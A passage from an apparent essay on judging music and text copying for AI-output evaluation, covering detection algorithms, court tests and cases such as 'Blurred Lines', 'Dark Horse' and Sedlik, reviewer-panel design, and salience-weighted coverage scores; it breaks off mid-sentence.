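McBrearty mainly objects to the goal of matching verdicts. He thinks the "Blurred Lines" verdict was wrong, and would give a point to any person or program that disagreed with it. Yuan and colleagues concede that the ruling is contested and that court decisions are an unreliable standard in general. Their result for full recordings may partly reflect this unreliability, because juries have sometimes heard the recordings too, and listeners could agree with a jury because the same singer's style or drum sound misled them both.

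Some of the labels do not come from verdicts. The highest-scoring pair, with a PMI of 100%, comes from a Japanese dispute that never reached a ruling because the publisher admitted the infringement and dismissed the songwriter. *Swirsky v. Carey* counts as infringement in the 2020 and 2023 studies, although the 2004 appeal decision only revived the claim and sent it back for trial.

The cases are also unrepresentative. Of 301 cases in the archive that Yuan and colleagues used, only 40 met their criteria, which included having recordings of both songs. People usually settle or abandon the clearest disputes, so the archive holds mostly doubtful ones. The researchers excluded cases about sampling and cases that depended on whether copyright protected the shared material. McBrearty doubts that the second exclusion makes sense, because judging substantial similarity always involves considering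 how commonplace the shared notes are. The exclusion also removes the cases where counting notes should fail most often, such as two songs that share a tune from the public domain. In one similar case that remained, a drum track in a Pfizer commercial was nearly identical to the claimant's, but the claimant lost because the pattern was so common.

An evaluator of generated music should therefore not expect the same success rates, although one difference favours the algorithms. In *Selle v. Gibb*, the songs had a PMI of 63%, but the Bee Gees won because Ronald Selle could not show that they had heard his song. The case counts as an error for PMI, but if a generator had been trained on Selle's song, that defence would not be available and the high score might be right.

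The other difference is scale. The 2023 cutoff caught 78% of the infringing pairs and wrongly flagged 27% of the others. Pairs drawn at random would produce fewer false alarms than litigated ones, but even a low rate would produce many in a search of a whole catalogue. Musicologize's checker partly addresses this by comparing every score with those of hundreds of unrelated pairs. But its 29 algorithms give "Twinkle, Twinkle" and "Ode to Joy" scores from 0% to 99%, and 15 of them rate the two tunes as more alike than 95% of unrelated pairs of pop songs.

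### Detectors that work on recordings

Most of these algorithms need written notes, which nobody has for a generated song. In *MelodySim*, Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that works directly on audio. They made three variations of each of 1,568 instrumental songs, keeping the melody nearly intact while changing the instruments, key, tempo and accompaniment. The detector learned to give variations of the same song similar representations. To compare two songs, it cuts them into ten-second windows, scores every pair of windows, and reports plagiarism if more than 20% of the windows in each song have a match in the other.

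Lu and colleagues' detector was right 97% of the time on test songs, missing almost no variations and wrongly matching 6% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, a search of a million songs would return about 60,000 false matches. The test was also fairly easy, because one in seven of the matching pairs compared a recording with itself. Twelve people rated a sample on a seven-point scale. They gave the variations 4.53 for melodic similarity and 3.94 for similarity in everything else, compared with 1.90 and 2.27 for unrelated songs. The variations therefore sounded alike in more than melody, and Lu and colleagues suspect that their detector also responds to texture.

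The 20% rule works poorly for short, important copying. A three-minute song has 18 windows, so at least four must match for the detector to flag it. A ten-second hook sung three times would fill about three windows, so the detector would not flag a song that copied it.

Liu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Music Plagiarism Detection*, designed a score for that situation. Their method cuts both melodies into short overlapping clips, measures the edit distance d between clips (how much one must change to match the other), and converts it to a similarity of ln(1 + e^(−d)) / ln 2. Identical clips score 1, a distance of 1 gives 0.45, and a distance of 3 gives 0.07, so a few near-exact passages outweigh a lot of vague resemblance. They tested the method on 29 real pairs, all of them plagiarism, so the test doesn't measure how often it flags innocent pairs.

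*MelodySim* has no results on court cases, and detectors trained on artificial examples may not work on real ones. *Music Plagiarism Detection* (2026) makes this criticism of the field and introduces 72 pairs of real songs, some plagiarized and some authorized remakes, with the times at which the similar passages begin. Given a passage from one song, a program had to find the matching passage among about 25,000 four-bar segments from 174 songs. The best method, a hand-written formula that combines pitch, rhythm and chords, ranked the right segment first, to within a second, only 4.0% of the time, and in its top ten 15.4% of the time. A neural network had done best when choosing among only about 150 marked passages, ranking the right one first 25.6% of the time, but it did so only 2.2% of the time in the full search.

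The 4.0% and *MelodySim*'s 97% come from different tasks, and finding one passage among thousands is much harder than judging a single pair. But an evaluator has to do that kind of search when a generator might have copied any song in its training data.

*Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach* (Hwang and Hwang, 2024) proposes listeners' judgments as a better standard than verdicts. It describes a plan to write five piano pieces and alter the melody, rhythm and chords of each by roughly 0%, 30%, 50% or 100%. Listeners would say whether each version is plagiarized and why, which would show how much each feature matters. Hwang and Hwang have published only this design and a proposal to use a language model as judge.

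*Examining melodic similarity across human, computational, and legal perspectives* reports a study in which listeners heard songs from real cases, rated how similar the melodies were, and separately made a forced choice about whether copying might have occurred. The courts' rulings tended to agree with the forced choices, while the scores of MiRA, a tool for detecting replicated audio, followed the similarity ratings more closely. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues found in 2023 that similarity ratings predicted rulings better than yes-or-no answers about infringement did. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, since Yuan's listeners had to apply a legal definition and mostly answered "no". Evaluators who use a listening panel should ask about similarity and copying separately and report both answers.

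## Why similarity experts disagree, and who decides

The melody programs tried to predict court rulings, many of which came from trials where each side's musicologist described the same two songs differently. Sometimes the experts disagree about facts, such as which notes the composer wrote down. Sometimes they agree on the notes but disagree about filtering, because one counts a shared feature that the other considers common property. They can also agree on both and still disagree about how important the shared part is. An evaluator needs to know which of these is in dispute, since a better transcription may settle an argument about notes but not one about importance.

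### Expert ears and ordinary ears

American courts have divided the job of judging similarity between experts and ordinary listeners since *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946). Ira Arnstein, a songwriter, accused Cole Porter of plagiarizing his music in "Begin the Beguine" and other hits. The trial judge dismissed the case without a trial, and the Second Circuit revived it.

In Arnstein v. Porter, Judge Jerome Frank wrote that a claimant has to prove both that the defendant copied and that the copying went far enough to be wrongful. Experts could analyze the songs and testify about whether Porter had copied. Frank excluded that kind of analysis on whether the copying was wrongful, and asked instead how ordinary listeners would respond. He reasoned that a popular song earns its money from the public, so the question was whether Porter had taken so much of what pleases lay listeners that he had taken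 something that belonged to Arnstein. Musicians could testify on this second point only to help the jury judge how the public would hear the songs.

Judge Clark dissented because he could not see why jurors should approach one half of a case with musical intelligence and the other with complete ignorance. The jury eventually sided with Porter.

Under Frank's rule, lay listeners decide what is important in a song. That is sensible if importance means what the public pays for, since people don't need training to know which part of a song they hum. But a lay listener can't tell whether the composer invented that part or borrowed it from a hymn. The Second Circuit later loosened the rule for software in *Altai*, letting trial judges decide how much expert help to accept on wrongful copying, because few jurors can read code.

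### The extrinsic and intrinsic tests

The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California and therefore many music and film cases, draws the line differently. The panel opinion in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) sets out the court's two tests, both of which a claimant must pass. The extrinsic test compares the objective features of the works after removing whatever the claimant does not own. The intrinsic test is whether an ordinary, reasonable observer would find the works substantially similar in their "total concept and feel".

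| Test | Who decides | Expert evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Arnstein*, whether copying happened | Jury, or a judge sitting without one | Allowed |
| *Arnstein*, whether it was wrongful | The same, judging as ordinary listeners | Only on how the public would hear the works |
| Ninth Circuit, extrinsic | Judge before trial if the answer is clear, otherwise the jury | Allowed |
| Ninth Circuit, intrinsic | Jury, or a judge sitting without one | Excluded |

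Under Frank's rule, experts can analyze the works only to show whether copying happened. Under the extrinsic test, they also testify about which shared features are original, so they have far more influence over filtering.

The tests have changed a good deal since the court created them in 1977, as Judge Johnstone recounts in a concurrence in *Sedlik*. The 1977 case was about whether the McDonald's character Mayor McCheese infringed the copyright in *H.R. Pufnstuf*, a children's television show. At that time, the extrinsic test asked whether the works shared ideas, and the intrinsic test asked whether they expressed those ideas in similar ways. Judges kept adding features to the extrinsic test until, in *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990), the court acknowledged that it covered nearly every concrete element of a work and that the intrinsic test had become "virtually devoid of analysis".

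### "Blurred Lines": a dispute about everything

In *Williams v. Gaye*, Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams asked a California court to declare that "Blurred Lines" did not infringe Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". Gaye's children counterclaimed and won a jury verdict in 2015. The final judgment awarded them about $5.3 million and half of the future songwriting and publishing revenue from "Blurred Lines".

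The trial judge limited the Gayes to the sheet music deposited with the Copyright Office, so Gaye's recording was not part of the claim. The Gayes' main expert, Judith Finell, described a "constellation" of eight similarities, including a signature phrase, the hooks, a short theme she called Theme X, the bass and keyboard parts, and the choice of percussion. Ingrid Monson, a Harvard professor also testifying for the Gayes, played mash-ups of parts of the two songs to show that they fitted together. Sandy Wilbur, the expert for Thicke and Williams, disputed each point and found no substantial similarity in melody, rhythm, harmony, structure or lyrics.

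The experts disagreed partly about facts. Finell read the deposited sheet music as a kind of shorthand that implied parts a musician would fill in, while Wilbur objected that some of what Finell compared was not in the sheet music. The appeals court treated this as a question for the jury.

The experts also disagreed about filtering, for example in the signature phrases. Finell pointed out that both phrases begin with repeated notes and the same rhythm, share three pitches in a row in one bar and two in the next, and end with one word sung over several notes. Many unrelated songs would fit most of that description. The case for the phrases' importance rested largely on labels such as "signature phrase" and "hook", which already assume that the material matters. The mash-ups added little on any of these points, because two songs with compatible chords and a similar tempo can fit together without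 any copying.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in 2018 by two votes to one, mainly on procedural grounds. Thicke and Williams had not asked for judgment as a matter of law at the right stage of the trial, so the majority would overturn the verdict only if no evidence at all supported it. Finell's testimony was enough to meet that standard.

Judge Nguyen, dissenting, compared the songs directly and found that they differed in melody, harmony and rhythm. She accused the majority of letting the Gayes "copyright a musical style". She accepted that a combination of ordinary elements can be original, but said the accused song has to contain the same combination. In her view, Finell had picked out short fragments that did not match closely, and grouping them did not change that. The majority replied that its decision rested on settled limits to appellate review.

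Nguyen made the better musical argument, at least about the notes on the page. The majority never held that the songs were similar in the way Finell described. The verdict therefore shows that the jury preferred one side, but not whether it accepted Finell's reading of the sheet music, her view of what was original, or her view of what was important. Anyone who uses the case to test a similarity score is wrongly assuming that the verdict settled all three questions.

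### "Dark Horse": a dispute about filtering

*Gray v. Hudson* is much easier to analyse because the experts mostly agreed about the notes. The Christian rapper Marcus Gray, known as Flame, and his co-writers claimed that Katy Perry's 2013 hit "Dark Horse" copied an ostinato, a short phrase that repeats under the vocals, from their song "Joyful Noise". The table shows the ostinato in scale degrees, beside the opening of a much older tune.

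| Note | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Joyful Noise" (minor key) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Dark Horse" (minor key) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas" (major key) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

The first six notes of the two disputed figures match. The Christmas song matches "Joyful Noise" for seven notes if you ignore the difference between major and minor, as the record labels did in their comparisons with Suno's output.

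Todd Decker, the musicologist for Gray's side, relied on a combination of features. Both figures have eight notes in an even rhythm, a similar descending shape and a similar synthesizer sound, and both stand out in a sparse arrangement. He conceded that no single feature would have been enough, but he had not found another piece that descended in the same way. Lawrence Ferrara, the defence's musicologist, answered with earlier music that used the same material. In 2019 the jury found infringement, awarded about $2.8 million, and attributed 22.5% of the song's profits to the ostinato.

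The trial judge overturned the verdict in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit agreed with her in 2022. It held that every shared feature was commonplace and that the shared part of the figure arranged musical building blocks in a conventional way. An eight-note repeating phrase leaves a composer few choices, so protecting this one would have come close to giving Gray a monopoly over the minor scale. The court accepted the similarities Decker described but held that copyright did not protect them.

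The disagreement was therefore almost entirely about filtering. The jury's 22.5% figure reflected the ostinato's importance to Perry's earnings, but the test for infringement concerns what she took from "Joyful Noise". The courts never had to weigh how much the ostinato mattered to "Joyful Noise", because they had already filtered it out.

Decker's claim that the combination was distinctive has a weakness. Suppose that a musicologist can describe any song with 20 yes-or-no features, such as a minor key or a sparse arrangement, and that the features are independent and each occurs in half of all songs. Two unrelated songs will agree on about ten of the 20. A third song has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching them on all ten. An expert who lists what two songs share will therefore nearly always find a combination that is rare elsewhere, even if nobody copied anything.

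Harrison's case was different because one song arranged its motifs in an unusual pattern, and the other had the same small ornament in the same place. To guard against mistaking accidental combinations for copying, an analyst can list the source's features before hearing the accused work, then count how many of them appear in unrelated songs of the same genre.

### What the performance does to the verdict

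Jurors usually judge a composition by listening to a performance of it, so they also hear a singer, a tempo and instruments that the composition's copyright may not cover. Jamie Lund, a law professor, tested the effect of performance in *An Empirical Examination of the Lay Listener Test in Music Composition Copyright Infringement* (2011). She had groups of lay listeners compare the same compositions in performances that were more or less alike. Listeners judged the compositions to be more similar when the performances were more similar, although the notes were the same.

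Lund's result suggests that jurors can err in both directions. They may blame a songwriter for using the same drum sound and tempo as an earlier hit, and they may miss a copied melody in another genre. Unlike participants in an experiment, jurors spend days on a case and hear expert evidence and legal instructions, but under the intrinsic test the experts cannot tell them which similarities to ignore. The same problem may explain why individual listeners' judgments matched court rulings poorly in the studies by Yuan and colleagues.

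Music generators make the problem worse, because a user who asks for 1960s soul will get a song that sounds like 1960s soul whether or not it copies a tune. An evaluator can measure the effect by having musicians record four versions of a pair of songs and playing each version to a different group of listeners. The numbers in this invented example are the percentage of listeners who say the second song copies the first.

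| | Similar performance | Different performance |
|---|---|---|
| Same melody | 80% | 45% |
| Different melody | 40% | 10% |

Changing the melody shifts the share of listeners who say a song was copied by 37.5 percentage points on average, and changing the performance shifts it by 32.5. These listeners respond to style almost as much as to the tune. If 40% of them said that a generated song copied a hit, that share would be no higher than for an unrelated melody in the same style.

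### The tattoo case and the future of the intrinsic test

The *Sedlik* case shows the opposite error, in which lay observers find no similarity between works that trained observers find almost entirely similar. Jeffrey Sedlik photographed Miles Davis in 1989 with a finger to his lips, after arranging the lighting and Davis's fingers, hair and clothes. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg (Kat Von D) traced the photograph and tattooed the portrait on a friend, with the photograph hanging beside her. Her shop advertised the tattoo as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

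A jury examined the tattoo on the friend's arm and found it not substantially similar to the photograph. Tattoo artists who filed a brief with the appeals court thought the medium explained every difference. On 2 January 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the verdict. They would not second-guess the jury on the intrinsic test, and because a claimant has to pass both tests, they did not rule on the extrinsic one.

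Two of the three, Judges Wardlaw and Johnstone, wrote concurrences urging the court to abandon the intrinsic test, and said that without it they would have found infringement. Wardlaw objected that a test of "total concept and feel" conflicts with the Copyright Act, which excludes concepts from protection, and that a work's feel may come from elements nobody owns. She thought a jury's impression that two works are alike could be useful evidence, but the absence of that impression proves much less, particularly when one work is a photograph and the other is a tattoo.

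Johnstone's main complaint was that the test treats the parties unequally. A defendant can win before trial by showing that the works fail the extrinsic test, and can use the same argument to overturn a verdict, as Perry did. A claimant who loses on the intrinsic test has almost no recourse. Johnstone wrote that the court had never reversed a jury's finding of no infringement under that test. He also cited Mark Lemley's argument that the rules exclude experts just when jurors need help separating protected elements from unprotected ones, which makes jurors more likely to find infringement in doubtful cases. This can hurt defendants at trial, but unlike claimants, they have a good way to correct the mistake.

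The verdict is somewhat more defensible than the concurrences suggest. Copyright does not cover Davis's face, and the tattoo left out the black background and added shading and movement. The trial judge inferred that the jurors thought Von Drachenberg had copied only unprotected elements. If so, they did the filtering themselves, but nobody can check because the jurors gave no reasons. There is also a reasonable argument for keeping lay observers in some role, since they are better placed than specialists to judge whether a copy would satisfy the original's audience.

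On 9 June 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the panel's earlier opinion and voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, which has 11 judges according to Legal Newsline. The order gave no reasons. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that Sedlik's lawyer asked the judges at the autumn hearing to stop using the intrinsic test. They had apparently not ruled by early December.

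Many other circuits already require courts to filter out unprotected elements before comparing works, according to Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit’s Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026). Until the larger panel decides, an evaluator in a Ninth Circuit case should prepare both an expert comparison of the protected elements and a controlled test with ordinary observers. If the panel drops the intrinsic test, the expert comparison will matter more.

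The wording of the intrinsic question is itself a problem when the copied fragment is short. A jury that considers the total feel of a long chatbot answer may find it nothing like a novel, even if the answer contains the novel's most important paragraph. A panel studying qualitative importance should ask about the copied paragraph rather than the whole answer.

### Other disputes over common material

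A song dispute that depends on similar questions may still reach a jury. The claimants say that Sam Smith and Normani copied an earlier song in their 2019 hit "Dancing With a Stranger". The Ninth Circuit revived the suit after a trial judge had ended it, and in September 2026 the judge said he was unlikely to dismiss it again, according to Law360's *Sam Smith Struggles To End 'Dancing With A Stranger' IP Suit*. The revival is not a finding that Smith and Normani copied anything.

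Filtering can also end a claim before a jury hears it. On the same day as the *Sedlik* opinion, a different Ninth Circuit panel decided *Yonay v. Paramount*, a dispute over the *Top Gun* films. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026) describes that decision as applying filtering strictly and firmly limiting claims that an arrangement of unprotected parts is itself original.

The Jamaican duo Steely & Clevie made a much broader claim, over the dembow rhythm that underlies most reggaeton. Their suit, *Browne v. Donalds*, involved more than 150 artists and nearly 2,000 songs. Law360's *Bad Bunny, Others Can't Ditch Suit Over Reggaeton's Origins* reports that in July 2026 Judge André Birotte, a federal judge in California, refused to rule for either side without a trial because a jury had to resolve factual disputes. Two months later he reversed himself and rejected the central claim.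 *Bad Bunny Scores Huge Win as Judge Reverses Ruling* (Giacomazzo, 2026) reports that he found the duo had built the claim from an "abstract amalgamation" of elements in three recordings instead of identifying one copyrighted work.

*Judge Denies Reconsideration in Reggaeton Dembow Copyright Case* (Costa, 2026) reports that Birotte refused to reconsider in December and that only claims of direct sampling remain. The lawyer Jameel Diaz had suggested in *Reggaeton Dispute Tests Boundaries Of Musical Rhythm IP* that the case might settle whether anyone can own a foundational rhythm. The ruling reportedly rests on a narrower ground, a flaw in how the claimants defined their work, and leaves open whether a particular drum pattern in a particular recording could be original.

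An evaluator can make the same mistake by comparing an output with the kick drum from one recording, the snare from another and the bass from a third. That combination describes a genre, and nearly any song in the genre will match it. The evaluator should choose one version of the source work before looking at any outputs. Character claims are an exception, because the character exists across several works.

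### Paid experts and their uses

In most of these cases each side hired its own musicologist, and critics doubt that a hired expert can be neutral. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this with experts from another field in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk on two scales, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, especially on the scale that left more room for judgement. Musicologists may behave differently, but deciding how important a musical phrase is leaves more room for judgement than either scale.

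Lawyers also choose which experts to call. Suppose only 30% of musicologists would find a given pair of songs substantially similar, and the claimant's lawyer consults five of them independently. The chance that at least one supports the claim is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. The defence will easily find an expert who disagrees. Jurors then see one expert on each side and may conclude that the profession is evenly divided, although 70% of musicologists would not find the songs substantially similar.

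The case for keeping experts is that nobody else can do the filtering. A juror who has never heard of the pentatonic scale cannot know that both motifs of "He's So Fine" are ordinary. Cross-examination also produces facts that a neutral report might leave out. Decker conceded that no single feature was enough, which made it plain that Gray was relying on the combination. Harrison's own expert admitted that he had never encountered the pattern the two songs shared.

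A judge can appoint an independent expert, as the trial judge in *Altai* did with Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT. This removes the incentive to please a client, but it gives one person's opinion an authority that the parties may not be equipped to challenge. Several independent reviewers are safer than one, if the evaluator reports how much they agree.

### Rules for a panel that judges model outputs

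An evaluator who convenes a panel can control what the reviewers know, which a trial judge mostly cannot do. The reviewers should not know which model produced a passage, who is funding the study, or which answer the funder would prefer. The evaluator should mix the suspect pairs with controls, such as human-written passages from the same genre and outputs from a model that never saw the source. If a reviewer finds copying in a third of the controls, that reviewer's judgments of the suspect pairs are not reliable either.

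The panel should answer the questions about copying, originality and importance separately, and give a reason for each answer. Otherwise a reviewer who is sure that a model memorized a passage may overrate its importance. The best way to prevent this is to settle importance first, by having reviewers read or hear the whole source and mark the parts that matter most before they see any output. Analysts with the matching data and negative controls can decide whether copying happened, and the dispute between Liu and Cooper over five-word matches shows why they need to. People who know the genre can judge originality using a search of earlier works. For importance, the evaluator should ask both experts and ordinary readers and report their answers side by side.

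The raw percentage of matching answers exaggerates agreement when most answers are "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Here are invented results for two reviewers who each judge 100 passages and whose disagreements split evenly:

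| Question | Both say yes | Both say no | Disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model copy this? | 10 | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0.61 |
| Is it important to the source? | 8 | 72 | 20 | 80% | 0.32 |

For the second question, each reviewer says "yes" 18% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.18² + 0.82², or about 70% of the passages, so 80% agreement is a modest improvement over chance. With more than two reviewers or a graded scale, Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement.

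Adding reviewers helps. If the correlation between any two reviewers' ratings is r, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.32, a single reviewer's rating is unreliable, but the average of five has a reliability of 0.70 and the average of ten reaches 0.82. Averaging cancels out individual quirks but not shared errors. If ten reviewers all mistake a familiar voice for a familiar melody, their average will be wrong even though they agree. An average can also hide disagreement, since a passage that half the panel rates 1 and half rates 5 gets the same 3 as one that everyone rates 3. The evaluator should publish the spread of ratings and record each reviewer's answers both before and after any discussion.

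Reviewers should declare any payments from rightsholders or AI developers, any stake in the works, and the cases in which they have testified and for whom. They should also say whether they already knew the source, because someone who has loved a song for years may hear similarities to it that others don't. An interest need not disqualify a reviewer, and excluding everyone who has worked for a record label might leave few forensic musicologists to ask. The evaluator can recruit people who have worked for each side and report each group's scores separately.

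## Scoring copied passages by salience instead of length

If reviewers mark the most important parts of a work before they see any output, an evaluator can score copied passages by their salience instead of their length. Salience is how much a passage contributes to making the work distinctive and recognizable. The scores depend on the weight given to each part, and different reasonable weightings can rank the same two outputs in opposite orders.

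### A weighted version of coverage

Give every position in the source work, such as each word of a lyric or each note of a melody, a weight of zero or more, and make all the weights add up to 1. Then

salience-weighted coverage = sum of the weights of the copied positions

If all the weights are equal, the result is ordinary coverage. Using a plain word count therefore also means judging every word to be equally important.

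Suppose an invented 200-word lyric has an eight-word hook. Output A copies 40 words of a verse, and output B copies only the hook. By length, A scores 20% and B scores 4%. Now give the hook a total weight of 0.40 and let the other 192 words share the remaining 0.60 equally:

A = 0.60 × 40/192 = 12.5%

B = 40%

The hook's weight of 0.40 is also invented, so the evaluator needs to show how the scores change at other weights. If the weight is h, B scores h and A scores (1 − h) × 40/192. The two scores are equal when h is 40/232, or about 0.17.

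| Weight of the hook | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (all words equal) | 20% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 18.8% | 10% |
| 0.17 | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| 0.40 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 8.3% | 60% |

An evaluator should report the 0.17 threshold with the scores, so that a reader who thinks 0.40 is too high can see how far the weight would have to fall before A scored higher than B. At the threshold, each word of the hook counts as much as five words of verse, because A copied five times as many words as B.

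In a long work, even a vital passage may get a small score. For 300 words of Ford's prose to score 10% in a 200,000-word memoir, each would need about 67 times the average weight. Dividing the weighted score by ordinary coverage helps because the ratio shows how important the copied words are compared with the average word. The ratio is 10 for output B and about 0.6 for output A. The judges' view of the three notes in *Newton* implies a ratio of about 1.

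This score was devised for this purpose and is not an established metric. Pendzich and Müllensiefen's rarity-weighted melody formula is the same calculation when the claimant's song is the reference, except that it sums over interval patterns instead of positions and weights them by rarity alone. The pyramid method for grading automatic summaries uses a related idea, weighting each fact by how many human summarizers included it. There does not appear to be a published version for copied text.

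Repeated passages need their own rule. If the hook occurs four times, it fills 32 of the lyric's 200 words, and an output that contains it once could have copied either 4% or 16% of the lyric, depending on whether one occurrence or all four are counted. The five-word measure in the dispute over book copying counts every occurrence. As Cooper points out, if a phrase appears in one of 30,000 outputs and six times in the book, the measure marks all six places as covered. For a salience score, it is simpler to treat a repeated hook as one passage and let the repetition raise its weight. Counting every occurrence as well would credit the repetition twice.

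### Surprisal and memorable film lines

Surprisal is the easiest source of weights because it requires no readers. The evaluator divides each word's surprisal under a reference model by the total for the work, so predictable words get little weight. But surprisal rarely gives a hook enough weight to outrank a longer passage. If an eight-word hook in a 200-word song averaged 9 bits per word and the other words averaged 5, the hook's weight would be 72 / (72 + 960), or 0.07. Repetition lowers the weight further, because by the second chorus the reference model has the words in its context and can predict them easily.

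The question is whether unusual wording makes a line matter to people. In *You had me at hello*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012) studied the scripts of about 1,000 films and the lines from them that visitors to the Internet Movie Database had listed as memorable. They paired each of these lines with an unlisted one of the same length that the same character spoke nearby. The speaker, scene and length were nearly the same within each of the roughly 2,200 pairs, so any consistent difference should come from the wording. One pair, from *Jackie Brown*, is "Half a million dollars will always be missed" and "I know the type, trust me on this."

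Six people who had not seen the films picked the listed line 78% of the time on average, with individual scores from 58% to 100%. About 11,300 people later took the test online and averaged 72%, although the researchers could not stop them from looking up the answers. So people can often recognize a memorable line from its words alone.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues then used simple language models trained on news text to measure how probable each line was. The listed line was less probable in about 60% of pairs, but its grammar was usually at least as ordinary as the other line's, and by one measure more ordinary. The listed lines were also easier to reuse elsewhere. They had fewer third-person pronouns in 64% of the pairs that differed on this point, and fewer past-tense verbs in 58%. A classifier that combined these features with similarity to advertising slogans picked the listed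 line 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Unusual wording is some evidence of salience, but weights based on it alone would favour the wrong line in about four pairs out of ten. Weights based on how easily people can reuse a line would give low scores to some protected writing, such as Ford's sentence about never having seen anyone closer to death, which is in the past tense and depends on the scene.

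The listed lines also clustered near the beginnings of films and especially near the ends. This supports giving openings and endings extra weight, though an average over 1,000 films can't show that a particular film's ending matters.

### Quotations, highlights and summaries

An evaluator could instead count how often other people quote each line. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues tried this with search engines and ran into three problems. Searching for a line alone also finds people who use the same sentence without quoting the film. Adding the film's title excludes most real quotations, because people who quote a famous line seldom name its source. Counts also vary enormously between blockbusters and obscure films. They used the counts only to filter their pairs of lines, keeping those where the listed line had more than five results and at least twice as many as its partner. Comparing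 lines within one work avoids the third problem but not the other two.

Readers' highlights are more precise, because an e-reader such as the Kindle records exactly which words people marked. But the Kindle also shows readers the most highlighted passages, which may attract more highlights. Readers tend to mark advice and aphorisms, while the scene a novel depends on may contain no sentence that anyone would want to save.

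A language model can also supply salience weights. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) has models summarize a document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, then checks which questions each summary answers. Information that survives in the shortest summaries counts as the most salient. A fact that appears only in the 200-word summaries scores 0.20 if all five lengths count equally, but 0.03 if each length counts in inverse proportion to its number of words. On two of the four document collections, these and other versions of the score matched human ratings about equally well. On the other two, a score based only on the 200-word summaries matched best.

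Close agreement with people therefore doesn't show how much more one passage should count than another. Summaries also measure the importance of information, not of expression. A ten-word summary of Ford's memoir would probably mention the pardon without preserving his prose. An evaluator who weighted the text that way would repeat the trial judge's mistake in the Ford case.

### What makes part of a song recognizable

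Music research measures salience directly, by timing how quickly people recognize a song from one part of it. In *Hooked* (2013), Burgoyne, Bountouridis and colleagues define a hook as the part of a piece that is easiest to recall. They built a game that starts playing a song at the beginning of a randomly chosen section, such as a verse or chorus. The player taps as soon as they recognize it. The sound then cuts out for a few seconds, and when it returns the player says whether the song has resumed in the right place. This check is meant to catch players who claim to recognize songs they don't know.

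In a pilot with 26 people and 160 sections from 32 songs, recognition took 5.2 seconds on average. Recognition times for sections of the same song differed by as much as 4 seconds. However, even with the settings the researchers chose for the full game, players passed the check about 72% of the time on songs they did not know.

The game also asked players which of two sections was catchier. Their choices were only weakly related to how quickly they recognized the sections. For each second faster that a player recognized one section than the other, the odds of choosing it rose by 6%.

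*The perceived catchiness of music affects the experience of groove* reports a similar gap. Recognition explained less than 4% of the variation in people's ratings of catchiness. Listeners recognized drum parts more often than bass, keyboard or guitar parts, but did not rate the drums as clearly catchier. Ratings also change with clip length. In *Exploring differences between groove and catchiness*, ratings of roughly the first second of a piece correlated only moderately with ratings of a longer clip. To find out whether listeners recognize a passage, an evaluator should therefore play the whole passage and test recognition rather than ask how catchy it is.

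Van Balen, Burgoyne and colleagues, in *Corpus Analysis Tools for Computational Hook Discovery* (2015), analysed data from a later version of the game with many more players, covering 973 people and 1,715 sections of 321 pop songs. From the recognition times, they estimated how quickly a typical player would recognize each section and looked for musical features that predicted this speed. The strongest predictor was a feature they interpreted as prominent vocals. Sections were also easier to recognize if they had a typical sound, typical melodies and harmonies, and a sound that recurred through the song. In the 99 songs with transcriptions, more repetitive melodies were easier to recognize.

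These results are a reason not to base weights for music on rarity alone. Pendzich and Müllensiefen's formula would give a high weight to a melody full of unusual intervals, but listeners tend to recognize the more conventional parts of a song sooner. They may also be recognizing the singer's voice, which isn't part of the composition. Still, the features explained only about 10% of the variation in recognition speed, and adding which song each section came from raised this to 47%. Marketing, radio play and personal history probably matter more than anything in the notes, and no formula based on the notes can include them.

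Recognition also depends on who is listening and when. *Who remembers the Beatles?* tested recognition of number-one American hits from 1940 to 2015. On average, 39% of participants recognized a given song, and recognition was higher for more recent songs (rank correlation 0.62). An evaluator should therefore compare sections of the same song among people who know it, and record the listeners' ages.

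Data from Shazam, an app that identifies songs, could provide salience weights without a panel. *Characterizing Listener Engagement with Popular Songs Using Large-Scale Music Discovery Data* examines when people use the app relative to a song's start, the entry of the vocals and the first chorus. But people generally open Shazam because they can't name a song, so the data show what catches the attention of people unfamiliar with a song rather than what listeners remember.

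### Asking people to choose between passages

Asking reviewers to rate a passage is still the most direct way to learn how important it is to a work, provided the evaluator asks about importance and not catchiness. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found it easier to judge which of two lines was more memorable than to judge one line on its own. An evaluator could likewise cut the 200-word lyric into 25 eight-word lines, show reviewers two at a time, and ask which matters more to the song.

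The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches, turns these choices into weights. It gives each line a value v such that

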